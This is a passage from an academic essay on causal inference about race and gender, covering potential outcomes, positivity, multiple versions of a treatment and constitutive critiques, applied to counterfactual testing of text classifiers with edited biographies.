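Marcellesi then describes an experiment that would assign race at random, supposing that race depends on biological factors and on the environment, including the social environment. Thirty days after conception, researchers randomly assign both to each embryo in a group, using genetic engineering for the biology and moving embryos between mothers for the environment. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but Holland had already said that such obstacles don't count. Each embryo exists before it receives a race, so it could have received a different one.

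Marcellesi acknowledges that the experiment fails if race depends on ancestry, since moving an embryo to a different mother does not change its biological parents. Whether race is an attribute in Holland's sense therefore depends on what race is, and we can't determine that from the definition of a potential outcome.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks the issue is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether someone whose race changed would still be the same person. A randomized trial works because researchers can vary the treatment while the distribution of every other property stays the same in both groups. If moving a woman from one group to the other changed all her other properties too, researchers could not learn from the comparison what the group in particular affects, even if everyone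 agreed that she was still the same woman. If race could vary independently, researchers could find out what it affects without settling whether she was the same woman.

Weinberger's criterion also explains why the embryo experiment seems irrelevant to most cases of discrimination. A candidate who was turned down for a job last week is asking about the employer's decision, not whether she would have got the job after a whole life as a member of another race. In that life she would probably never have applied. Weinberger's own account starts from the employer's decision and concerns the signals that reveal race to the employer.

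Independent variation is a better test than identity because it also applies to cases where identity isn't in question. A year of coaching may change a student a good deal, but she is clearly still the same person. If the coached students also moved to better schools, however, it would be unclear whether coaching caused the result, because coaching and school didn't vary independently.

### Tolbert's agnosticism

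Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgment about whether race causes any given outcome, because too many unmeasured factors confound the relationship. Tolbert treats whether race is in fact a cause as a separate question and does not defend an answer to it.

Part of the argument concerns positivity, the requirement that every kind of person in a study have some chance of receiving each value of the treatment:

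P(A = a | X = x) > 0

Positivity requires that every value of the treatment occur among people with each combination of the characteristics that the researcher holds fixed. Suppose that in some district every White family is rich and every Black family is poor. No comparison within that district can hold wealth fixed while race varies, however much data the researcher collects. Tolbert thinks that segregation and racism often produce something close to this, with exceptions such as affluent Black neighborhoods. Tolbert also argues that "race" combines many variables with different effects, which is a problem even when positivity holds.

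Tolbert credits Daniel Malinsky with an objection to the argument about positivity. Wealth is largely a consequence of race, so a researcher who wants the total effect of race should not hold wealth fixed, and then it doesn't matter that few families are both Black and rich. Tolbert answers with the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of race, in which a society creates races partly by giving groups different positions in a hierarchy. If that is right, wealth helps form and maintain racial categories as well as resulting from them.

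This is a good reason to distrust estimates of a race effect from survey data, but it does not establish Tolbert's conclusion, which covers every outcome. In an experiment that Weinberger discusses, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, some stereotypically Black and others stereotypically White. Any résumé could carry either kind of name, so positivity held by design. The same is true of tests on classifiers. If a collection of biographies includes no male nurses, the researcher can write a biography of one and run the classifier on it.

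### Running a classifier twice

A tester can try both settings on a classifier, as with Holland's light switch, because a classifier with fixed parameters meets the two conditions Holland named that make this possible. Temporal stability means that the response doesn't depend on when the test takes place, and causal transience means that the first test doesn't change the unit enough to affect the second.

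With a commercial chatbot, the response is no longer stable over time if the company updates the model between the two queries, and the first test affects the second if the first text is still in the conversation when the tester submits the second. Using one version of the model and starting a new conversation each time avoids both problems.

The tester can thus observe one outcome for a text about a woman and another for a text about a man, whereas Holland's critics had to argue that a second outcome was conceivable. But a causal effect requires two outcomes of the same unit, and the unit could be at least three things: the text, the person or event it describes, or the query to the model.

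Suppose first that the unit is the text. If a text is an exact sequence of words, then Nancy Lee's biography could not have contained "he" instead of "she", because the result would be a different text. Gender is then an attribute in Holland's strict sense, but so is every other property of a text, including its spelling mistakes. It would follow that nothing about a text could affect what a classifier does with it, which can't be right.

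People usually speak of texts more loosely, as when an author corrects a draft and still calls it the same essay. In this sense, Nancy Lee's biography can still be the same text after a change of name and pronouns. This is less clear if the editor also replaces a women's college with a men's college, or gives her a different specialty. The question is harder still for the topic of an article, since very little of a football report would remain if somebody changed its topic to monetary policy. But whether we call the two articles versions of one text doesn't affect the classifier's output for either, so the identity of the text doesn't matter, just as Weinberger argued about the identity of the person.

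If the unit is the person described, "same unit, different gender" means Nancy Lee herself as a man. The dispute about attributes then applies to her, and running the classifier twice doesn't help, because nobody knows what that man's biography would have contained. This difficulty is specific to concepts like gender. Holland's objection doesn't apply to food sentiment, even with the event as the unit, because the event behind a restaurant review is one diner's evening, and we can suppose that the kitchen had overcooked the lobster that evening. The objection also doesn't apply to gender in the artificial job applications of Toker and colleagues, because the applicants are fictional and "the same applicant" means whatever the researchers decided to hold fixed.

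The last option is to treat the query as the unit. A query is one run of a particular model, with particular settings and instructions, and the tester can insert any text into it. "Same unit, different gender" means that the same run receives a text about a man instead of a text about a woman. This satisfies Holland's first premise, because the query could receive either text, just as a plot of land could receive either of two fertilizers. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment has a similar structure, with an employer's reading of an application in place of the query. No one's race had to change, because the applicants didn't exist. An employer who has read a résumé can't read it again under another name as if for the first time, so the experiment could only estimate an average effect over many employers. A classifier can process each version as if for the first time, which gives the effect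 for a single case.

The choice of unit can change the size of the effect as well as the question being asked. Suppose again that the classifier gives Nancy Lee's biography a score of 0.90 for "nurse", and that the score falls to 0.70 when "he" replaces "she". With the query as the unit, the effect of being a woman is 0.20. Now suppose that, as a man, she would have had a one in four chance of becoming a nurse, with a biography that scores 0.70, and would otherwise have had a different career, with a biography that scores 0.02. Her expected score as a man is then 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.19. With the person as the unit, the effect is therefore 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71, most of which comes from the job market.

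Someone who suspects that the classifier is biased usually wants the smaller number, because she wants to know how it would have classified a man with the same career. The query is the right unit for her purposes, and the claim that gender can't be changed is no obstacle. But a query receives a whole text, and countless texts describe a man, so she still has to choose which one to compare with Nancy Lee's biography.

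## When there are many ways to change the same thing

A tester who wants to compare Nancy Lee's biography with a text about a man could change only the pronouns, change the first name too, or also replace a women's professional society with a men's one. Each edit sets gender to "man", but the classifier may score the results differently. Statisticians call these different ways of setting the same treatment value "versions of a treatment". They are a problem even for a concept like food sentiment, to which Holland's objection doesn't apply.

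### Hidden versions and the consistency assumption

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery to explain the problem. Suppose three surgeons of unequal skill operate at the same hospital. Each patient then has three potential outcomes under surgery, one per surgeon, but the usual notation allows only one, Y(surgery).

Rubin had excluded such cases with his stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It requires that one unit's treatment not affect another unit's outcome, and that no treatment have hidden versions that would lead to different outcomes. Separate queries to a classifier don't affect one another, so for classifiers the second requirement is the doubtful one.

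One more symbol makes that part exact. Let Y(c, k) be the outcome a unit would have if version k set its treatment to c. Treatment-variation irrelevance is the assumption that

Y(c, k) = Y(c, k′) for all versions k and k′ of c

If this holds, we can leave out k and write Y(c). The surgeons may still work at different speeds, as long as that doesn't affect the outcome under study. Versions that don't affect one outcome, such as survival, can still affect another, such as the size of the scar.

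The consistency assumption connects potential outcomes to data. Under this assumption, if a unit received c, the outcome we observed is Y(c). But suppose a patient survived an operation by the best of three surgeons. We observed only the outcome under that surgeon, and treating it as the outcome of "surgery" assumes that the patient would also have survived with either of the other two. When versions matter, we can safely say only that the outcome we observed for a unit that received c by version k is Y(c, k).

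Randomization doesn't remove the problem. Randomly assigning patients to surgery or radiation makes the two groups comparable, but the surgeons still differ in skill as much as before.

### Obesity, water and cholesterol

The best-known dispute about versions began with Hernán and Taubman's *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2008). Many observational studies had estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality, measuring obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by height squared. Hernán and Taubman argued that these studies violate consistency because they do not specify which interventions on BMI they compare, and different interventions may change mortality differently "even if they lead to the same BMI value in a given person". For example, a man could reach a BMI of 20 through moderate exercise or heavy smoking.

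They added that the problem affects two other conditions for causal inference, positivity and exchangeability. Exchangeability requires that the groups being compared would have had the same average outcome under the same treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán explain that a researcher who doesn't know what the underlying treatment was can't easily judge which confounders to control for. For example, people who are thin because they exercise and people who are thin because they smoke differ from their neighbors in different ways.

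In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) objected that the argument would rule out too much. If obesity is "too vague a concept" to have an effect, then so are high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Epidemiologists could then study only interventions, not the causes of disease, and nobody could say that obesity is responsible for 100,000 deaths a year.

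Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, applied the same standard to the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to water. He advised making the question more specific "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides about Hernán's article, does this in steps. He asks first about fresh water, then about a swig of fresh water, then about a swig from the Broad Street pump between August 31 and September 10. The final version also specifies that the drinker doesn't start rehydration treatment if diarrhea begins, and that the alternative is to drink only from other pumps.

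Because of the word "meaningful", the question can still leave out the color of the cup, which nobody thinks affects the risk of death. Anyone who stops adding details is therefore assuming treatment-variation irrelevance for the rest, and needs to know something about the subject to do so. A Londoner who thought bad air caused cholera would have seen no reason to name the pump.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in which total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Total cholesterol is "medium" if one component is high and the other low. The risk of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high component and 0.1 if HDL is. Their figures imply a risk of 0.48 in the whole population, so setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could make heart disease much more or much less likely,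 depending on which component is high.

They say a researcher asked what a medium level does could report both risks, assign probabilities to the two combinations, or answer "can't tell". Reporting only one of the risks would be misleading, yet a randomized trial would do just that. If the trial's drug happened to raise HDL, the researchers would find a risk of 0.1, and their data would not show that another drug could produce the same total and a risk of 0.8. An experiment on a classifier can mislead in the same way. A team that always made reviews negative by inserting the word "terrible" would get a precise and repeatable number, but it might measure only the effect of that word.

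Spirtes and Scheines then change the figures so that both combinations give a risk of 0.3. The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is now determinate, although there are still two ways to reach a medium level. Its effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, remains indeterminate. They point out that nothing in the causal graph makes the two risks equal. Faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference, rules out such coincidences, and they had to relax it to allow this case. This is a reason to demand evidence before believing that different versions of a treatment have the same effect.

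The claim that being female causes a person to suffer discrimination in hiring or pay is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* distinguishes three experiments that the claim could describe. One would change an applicant's sex and leave her qualifications alone. Another would change what the employer believes about her sex. The third would change law and custom to eliminate biased practices, and then test whether the differences in pay and hiring between men and women shrink. Holland thought the claim should mean the third. According to the entry, that reading is legitimate, but there is no reason to consider it the only one, and the three experiments would probably have different results. They differ more than the same operation done by three surgeons, because each experiment manipulates a different variable.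 A researcher should therefore check that versions of a treatment change the same variable before asking whether their results agree.

### Pearl's ideal intervention

Pearl answered Hernán and Taubman in a 2018 article with the same main title, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. He thinks they confused a state, such as being obese, with the means of producing it. His expression do(obesity = x) stands for the smallest change that would set obesity to x while leaving everything else intact, including the processes in the body that respond to obesity. It does not refer to a diet, an exercise program or an operation. He imagines "Lady Nature" raising the fat content of a certain muscle by 1% without touching anything that people would have to change to get the same result. If a diet also affects mortality in some other way, he counts that as a side effect of the diet, not an effect of obesity. Anyone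 interested in the diet can write do(diet = z), which is an equally legitimate but different quantity.

In a structural causal model, consistency can't fail, because the equation for the outcome Y gives the same result however its direct causes got their values. If a person's obesity is already x, setting it to x would change nothing. Pearl therefore regards consistency as a theorem, and thinks it looks like an assumption only to people who define potential outcomes by treatments.

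He also gives the example of tire pressure, which nobody can change without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air. Each of these can have its own side effects, yet drivers still talk sensibly about how tire pressure affects the ride. He argues that by Hernán and Taubman's criterion, even blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be hard to explain why doctors measure it.

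This leaves open what use it is to know the effect of an intervention that nobody can carry out. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, answers with a formula about acts that people can carry out. Let I be such an act, and suppose it affects the outcome Y only by changing X. Then

E[Y | do(I)] = Σ_x P(x | do(I)) E[Y | do(x)]

The sum runs over the possible values of X. P(x | do(I)) is the probability that the act produces the value x, and E[Y | do(x)] is the average outcome under the ideal intervention. In an invented example, obese people live to 75 on average, and would live to 81 if an ideal intervention gave them a normal weight. A diet that works for half of them and has no side effects would raise their average to 0.5 × 81 + 0.5 × 75 = 78. No act could add more than the full 6 years through weight loss, so if a program added 8, at least 2 would have to come from something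 else.

The ideal effect can therefore guide decisions even if nobody can produce it. Pearl illustrated this with two hypothetical findings in a comment under the 2015 blog post that became *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. If each unit of obesity shortens life by 20 years, searching for weight-loss methods is worth the effort even if they have side effects, but if it shortens life by 0.1 years, the search is a waste of money.

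Pearl also describes using do(x) only as a step in a calculation. One derivation of the effect of smoking on cancer uses do(tar), although nobody can directly set the amount of tar in a smoker's lungs. He compares this to using complex numbers to derive results about real numbers.

Claims about do(x) also have to be tested indirectly, and Pearl describes how. Suppose that in a model, a diet affects lifespan only through weight, and some hidden factor influences both who diets and how long people live. A researcher can use this model and observational data to calculate what a randomized trial of the diet would find, then run the trial. If the result differs from her calculation, the model is wrong and she can no longer rely on its estimate of the effect of weight. Pearl compares such tests to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus.

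The same reasoning applies to edited texts. In an invented example, a classifier scores a man's biography for "professor", and a tester turns it into a woman's biography in three ways. Changing only the pronouns lowers the score by 0.02. Changing the pronouns and the first name lowers it by 0.05. Changing the pronouns, the first name and the subject's memberships, so that a men's society becomes a women's one, lowers it by 0.12.

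If each edit fully set gender to "woman" and affected the score only through gender, the three drops would be equal under Pearl's formula. They aren't, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Perhaps the longer edits also change something else, for instance because the women's society has fewer professors among its members. The effect of gender alone could then be as small as 0.02. Or perhaps all three edits act only through gender, but pronouns alone don't reliably signal gender to the classifier. The effect is then at least 0.12. We can use Pearl's framework to detect that the description is wrong, but we would need a more detailed model to determine which explanation is right.

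### Concessions on both sides

Hernán has not accepted the idea of a manipulation-neutral effect. In a passage of *Does water kill?* that Pearl quotes, he replied that different interventions often give different estimates, so it is unclear whether structural equation models are always scientifically meaningful. His university web page still lists the effect of obesity on mortality among questions that people take for granted but aren't good scientific questions.

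The cholesterol example shows the strength of his position. Suppose a researcher who has never heard of HDL and LDL draws an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease, sees no confounding, and calculates the risk under do(total = medium) from the people whose total is medium. On Spirtes and Scheines' first set of figures, she would get 0.61, because about 73% of those people have high LDL. Her model gives a definite answer, but a drug that set every patient to one of the two combinations of HDL and LDL would produce a risk of 0.1 or 0.8.

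According to Lundberg's slides, a defender of causal graphs would reply that an effect is vague only if the graph is too imprecise, and that an imprecise graph is wrong. That is a fair defense of Pearl's theory, but the researcher must still supply the missing detail, in the graph instead of in the description of an act, because writing do(x) doesn't supply it.

Pearl concedes much of this. He agrees that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that a list of many factors would describe obesity better. But making X that whole list replaces the vague treatment with a more specific one, as Hernán and Taubman wanted. Pearl also accepts that partly specified acts, such as "exercise at least half an hour each day", have a range of possible effects unless one adds further assumptions. In a footnote to his 2019 article, he leaves such compound treatments to another paper and limits the argument to variables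 that nobody can manipulate. The article therefore answers Holland's worry about causes that can't be changed better than it answers Hernán and Taubman's worry about causes that can be changed in too many ways.

The other side concedes that the intervention need not be one that people can carry out. VanderWeele and his co-authors said so in a letter, and Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce asked in their *Authors' Reply* (2016) what makes an intervention well defined. VanderWeele (2018) proposed a definition in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*. A hypothetical intervention that sets X to x is well defined if, for each individual, X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail a single value of the outcome Y, or a single probability distribution over its values.

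By this definition, being a human act is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cause to be well defined. A change in one gene can be well defined even if nobody can make it yet, much as Daniel and colleagues argued about BRCA1. Taking pill A is a human act, but the instruction "take pill A" is ambiguous when the pill works differently in the morning and in the evening. VanderWeele thought human acts were often clearer than other causes because we can easily imagine a person choosing differently while nothing else changes.

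VanderWeele thought his definition roughly matched Pearl's do-operator, but he and Pearl disagreed about how to treat temperature. VanderWeele considered it ambiguous to ask what would happen if a town were at 30 degrees instead of 40, since the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighboring towns might also have to differ. Pearl replied that do(temperature = 30) holds all those factors at their current values and changes only the temperature.

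Pearl and Hernán now agree that a description of X has to be detailed enough to determine the outcome, and that nobody needs to be able to produce X. They still disagree about what to do until the description is that detailed. Pearl would keep "the effect of obesity" as a target and improve the model, while Hernán would not report a number for it.

Hernán's demand is much easier to meet for a classifier than for obesity. An epidemiologist usually can't find out how each person in a survey came to have a BMI of 20, but a tester who edits a biography knows every word she changed. She can publish both texts along with the scores, so she has little excuse for reporting an effect of "gender" without them.

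### Three remedies

VanderWeele's appendix brings together three ways of dealing with an ambiguous treatment.

The most direct response is to specify the treatment further. A hospital can treat surgery by each surgeon as a separate treatment and estimate its effect. VanderWeele and Hernán note three problems: each surgeon may have too few patients, the records may not show who operated, and a patient who can't choose her surgeon wants to know about surgery in general. The first two problems hardly arise with a classifier, because queries are easy to run and the tester has the texts. But some of her readers may still want one answer about gender, which a list of scores for particular edits doesn't give them.

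She can also try to show that the versions agree. They only need to agree on the outcome she cares about, and VanderWeele observes that this is easier when the outcome is coarser. A treatment might be ambiguous for a patient's exact blood pressure but not for whether it is above 130. Similarly, the three edits to the man's biography change the score by different amounts but may all leave the label at "professor". Agreement on scores is harder to achieve because rewording alone can change a model's output.

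If the versions disagree, she can average over them. The average outcome under concept value c is then

E[Y(c)] = Σ_k P(k | c) E[Y(c, k)]

where P(k | c) is the share of units with value c that receive version k. This simple form assumes that the choice of version has nothing to do with how a unit would respond. That assumption fails if an editor changes memberships only in biographies that list many of them, and the classifier reacts more strongly to such biographies. The general result of VanderWeele and Hernán allows for this by giving each unit the version that it would in fact have received.

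Researchers can estimate this average without recording the versions. If they assign the treatment at random, the difference in average outcomes between the two groups already includes the versions in the proportions that occurred in the trial. In observational data, they must also control for anything that influences both the treatment and its version, even if it has no other influence on the outcome. In VanderWeele and Hernán's example, a patient's health plan may affect both whether she has surgery and who performs it. With biographies found online, the subject's occupation could be such a factor, since it is related to gender and may also affect whether a biography mentions memberships.

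All this assumes that the treatment comes first and the version second, as when an editor is told to "make this review negative" and then chooses the words. In existing reviews, the words come first and a reader then assigns the label "negative", which merges many different texts into one value. VanderWeele and Hernán also discuss this order, using data on loneliness from 229 older adults in Chicago. They split the participants at 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80. A score above 35 was associated with 2.44 more points on a depression scale from 0 to 60.

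If they had controlled for all confounding, which they doubt, the 2.44 points would be the difference between two groups in an unusual experiment. The experiment would give each person in one group a loneliness level drawn at random from those of similar people above 35, and each person in the other group a level drawn from those of similar people at or below 35. They admit that nobody could realistically do this. The equivalent for reviews is easy, because a tester can draw negative and positive reviews at random from comparable restaurants and run the classifier on them. But the result includes the effects of every other difference between the two sets of reviews.

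### Choosing the weights

An average depends on its weights. Suppose 70% of the edits in a test change only pronouns, 20% change pronouns and name, and 10% change memberships as well. The average drop in the "professor" score is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.036

With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, it is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.089

The second figure is about two and a half times the first, although the classifier, the biography and the three edits are the same.

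The weights can also reverse a comparison between models. The score of a second invented classifier, B, falls by 0.05 whichever edit the tester makes.

| Edit | Drop, classifier A | Drop, classifier B | Weights, mostly short edits | Weights, mostly long edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Pronouns and name | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pronouns, name and memberships | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
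| Average drop, A | | | 0.036 | 0.089 |
| Average drop, B | | | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A looks less sensitive to gender than B when a test uses mostly short edits, but more sensitive when it uses mostly long ones. VanderWeele and Hernán give a similar warning about medicine. A claim that a treatment is better than the control "on average" always refers to how versions are currently assigned. If doctors rarely use the best version of the control, giving that version to everyone might work better than the treatment.

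In a typical editing experiment, the weights depend on how the crowdworkers or language model tend to rewrite text and on how the instructions described the task, rather than on anyone's deliberate choice. An editor that makes the fewest possible changes will produce weights like the first set. The average therefore depends on both the classifier and the editor, so a different editor could produce a different average for the same classifier.

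Weights from actual texts are better justified if the question is what will happen when people use the classifier. An employer who plans to use it on job applications could find out how often women's applications differ from men's in pronouns only, in pronouns and names, or in pronouns, names and memberships. If the second set of weights matches those frequencies, 0.089 is the more relevant figure. But it is relevant only to that employer, and it will be out of date if applicants start leaving out their memberships.

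VanderWeele and Hernán describe a similar choice in a study of how heart disease would change if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. One hypothetical policy raised everyone below that threshold to exactly 30 minutes. The other gave each of them an amount drawn at random from the amounts done by similar people who already exercised at least 30 minutes. For biographies, the first policy corresponds to making the smallest edit that makes the subject a woman, which gives 0.02 for classifier A. The second corresponds to making the text resemble women's biographies as they usually are, which gives 0.089 if the weights in the last column are typical.

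Answering a question about the model alone requires no weights, because the classifier determines the three drops, while the weights come from an editor or a population of texts. Someone who wants to know how the model works should therefore report 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12 separately, each with a description of the edit. The separate figures are also more informative than an average, since the jump from 0.05 to 0.12 suggests that the classifier responds to memberships. An auditor who has to guarantee that no edit of this kind matters much needs only the largest figure, 0.12.

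Explaining one prediction requires fewer choices than comparing two groups of texts. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) notes that donated livers differ in quality, but there is only one way of not receiving a transplant. Likewise, Nancy Lee's biography already exists in a single version, so the tester has to specify a version only for the male text she compares it with. If the tester compares women's biographies in general with men's, she has to specify versions of both.

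Groups may also appear to respond differently to a treatment because they received different versions of it, as Lundberg warns. Suppose the average drop is 0.09 for lawyers' biographies and 0.04 for nurses'. Gender may affect the classifier's output more for lawyers than for nurses, or lawyers may list more memberships, so that the editor made longer changes to their biographies. Applying the same kind of edit to both groups would show which explanation is right.

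## When a concept cannot be changed without changing what makes it up

A tester who turns a man's biography into a woman's changes some words and assumes that everything else about the text can stay the same. Several philosophers and legal scholars think it is a mistake to assume the same about people. They think much of what researchers call the effects of race or sex is part of what race or sex is, so neither can change while everything else about a person stays fixed.

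### Modularity

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) criticizes modularity on these grounds. Modularity is the requirement that each variable in a causal model can be set without directly setting the others. The do-operator relies on modularity because it replaces one equation of the model at a time.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. A simple causal model has two lines, with S for sex, D for the choice of department and A for admission:

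- D = f(S)
- A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex on admission to the math department, a researcher sets D to math for everyone and compares the admission rates under do(S = male) and do(S = female). Setting D cuts the link between sex and department in the first line and assumes that the second line still holds.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They call math "a male-y thing", meaning that part of being a man or a woman in our society is that people expect men to do math and women to do something else. If men and women chose departments in the same way, being a woman would mean something different, and admissions officers might no longer respond to it as they do now. So changing f might also change g.

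Applied to racial discrimination, the argument has three premises:

1. An employer discriminates because of race only if race causes the employer to treat someone worse.
2. Something can be a cause in a causal model only if we can set it separately from the other variables.
3. Race consists partly of social features, such as where people live, what work they do and what others expect of them, so we can't set it separately from those features.

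It follows that causal models can't capture racial discrimination. The first premise is widely held. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* that social scientists and some Supreme Court Justices define "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination, as an outcome caused by race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't doubt that discrimination exists, so they conclude that this definition is wrong.

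### Capes and sticks

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes the fullest case against the definition in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. She thinks the sketch answers the objection that nobody can manipulate race, since an experimenter can always manipulate the signs of it. Her own objection is that treating such an experiment as a measure of the effect of race reduces race to its signs. She is a constructivist about race, meaning she thinks slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation created racial categories and made certain physical features important.

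Kohler-Hausmann illustrates this with an imaginary island whose upper class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks. Royals have the best jobs and most of the wealth, and other people step off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist might ask whether the islanders would have stayed on the sidewalk if the Royal had had no cape or stick and nothing else had changed. Kohler-Hausmann answers that a lot else would have changed, because the islanders would no longer have seen a Royal coming. The cape has its effect only because of everything else that makes the Royals a class. An anthropologist who didn't know this might mistake the islanders' deference to their superiors for making room on a narrow sidewalk.

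Kohler-Hausmann thinks the anthropologist needs a constitutive explanation, which accounts for what something does by describing what it consists of. If a spoon strikes a wine glass and the glass breaks, the blow is the cause. The glass's fragility also explains the break, but fragility consists in how the glass's molecules are arranged and is not an earlier event. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of August, which is by definition part of summer in the Northern Hemisphere, not a cause of it. Changing what something consists of can also turn it into something else. Rearranging a diamond's atoms into the structure of graphite would not show how a diamond behaves with one property altered, because it would no longer be a diamond.

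Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that a trait can cause bad treatment without the kind of discrimination that concerns the law. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is unfair, and changing an applicant's earlobes would change it. But earlobes have no social meaning, and people with attached earlobes don't face the same treatment when they look for a job or a home. Kohler-Hausmann therefore defines discrimination as acting on, or reproducing, some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Measuring an effect is not enough to apply this definition, because one needs an account of the category and a moral view about it.

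### The employee who married Bill

In October 2019, the US Supreme Court heard cases about whether the federal ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. The lawyer Pamela Karlan described two employees, a man and a woman, who both say they married a man called Bill at the weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. If the man had been a woman, he would have kept his job, so Karlan called this discrimination because of sex. The federal government's lawyers answered that the man should be compared with a woman in a same-sex relationship, whom the employer would also have fired.

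| | Married to a man | Married to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Male employee | Fired | Keeps job |
| Female employee | Keeps job | Fired |

Both sides change the employee's sex and hold one fact about the marriage fixed. Karlan keeps the spouse's sex, which gives a woman married to a man. The government keeps the marriage same-sex, which gives a woman married to a woman. Neither side can keep both facts, because the sexes of two spouses determine whether their marriage is a same-sex one. Three variables with two values each would normally give eight combinations, but only four can occur here.

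Both descriptions are true of the man who lost his job. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020), in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, argue that facts about him as an individual therefore can't determine what "had he been a woman" means. In their view, each side chose the comparison that matched its opinion about whether employers may insist that men be attracted to women. They would ask instead whether the social expectations attached to men and women explain the firing, and then whether the law should let employers enforce those expectations. (The Court ruled for the employees in 2020, without adopting this approach.)

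Dembroff and colleagues also describe an employer who fires anyone, male or female, for being emotive, sensitive and caring, because he considers these qualities effeminate and does not respect them. Changing an employee's sex would not change his decisions. They still count the firings as "because of sex", since he dislikes the qualities for their association with women.

### Holding everything else fixed

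Pearl defined the direct effect of race on hiring roughly as the effect race has when we hold everything else fixed. Hu (2026), in *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, an early workshop draft, objects that this procedure has no natural stopping point, so a researcher who uses it cannot avoid these choices. If race affects hiring through qualifications, we hold qualifications fixed. But race also affects which jobs people apply for, what they wear to an interview and how they answer the questions. Even an employer's open hostility could work through an intermediate step, such as how much he trusts the applicant. Once we hold every step fixed, no effect is left, and we would have to conclude that nobody ever discriminates.

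A text classifier receives only words, so a concept can influence its output only through them. If a tester holds every word fixed, the effects of gender, sentiment and topic are all zero, even for a badly biased classifier. She has to let some words change, and she needs a reason for choosing those words.

Hu argues that, in the case of race, such reasons are partly moral. She describes a company that hires mainly through referrals from its employees, whose social networks are racially segregated. As an invented example, suppose 60% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants have a referral, and the company hires 50% of applicants with a referral and 10% of the others, whatever their race. It then hires 34% of White applicants and 18% of Black applicants. If referrals are one of the ways race affects hiring, the effect of race is 16 percentage points. If they are a separate cause that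 correlates with race, a researcher should hold them fixed, and the effect is zero.

Hu thinks data alone can't settle which figure is right, because the answer also depends on which sources of inequality matter and who is responsible for them. She also gives the example of studies of police stops, which usually treat an officer's suspicion of a person as separate from the officer's perception of that person's race. If officers find the same behavior more suspicious in a Black man, such a study doesn't count the added suspicion as part of the effect of race. Hu therefore rejects the view that experts can measure discrimination first and leave the moral questions for later, which she calls the separability thesis.

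### Replies to the three premises

Kohler-Hausmann has good reasons to deny that discrimination is simply an effect of race. In the earlobe case there is an effect without discrimination, and the employer who despises effeminate qualities seems to discriminate without treating men and women differently. But researchers can detect unequal treatment without defining discrimination. Suppose the anthropologist hands out capes and sticks at random, and the islanders step aside for 90% of people who have them and 5% of people who don't. She then knows that the islanders treat people very differently depending on these cues. She still doesn't know what a Royal is, why people step aside or whether anyone should object, but she didn't need to know any of this to run the test.

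Kohler-Hausmann agrees that audit studies, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with résumés, can provide evidence of discrimination, but she denies that they do so by isolating the effect of race. She argues that people find them convincing because they already believe that applicants with the same credentials should be treated the same. That may explain why people judge the result to be discrimination, but people who disagree about that judgment can still agree that one set of applications received fewer replies. Some researchers make the cue itself, such as the name on a résumé, the treatment, so they don't have to manipulate race at all.

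A similar reply applies to Hu's example of referrals. Moral views may influence whether a researcher asks about the 16 points or the zero, but someone with opposite views would calculate the same two numbers from the same figures. The legal scholar and statistician James Greiner suggests that judges and ordinary people can debate such choices as intelligently as experts can, but Hu doubts that many of them could find the relevant assumption in a complicated statistical analysis. Her worry is serious for expert testimony but less so for tests of classifiers, because anyone can read two versions of a biography and see what changed.

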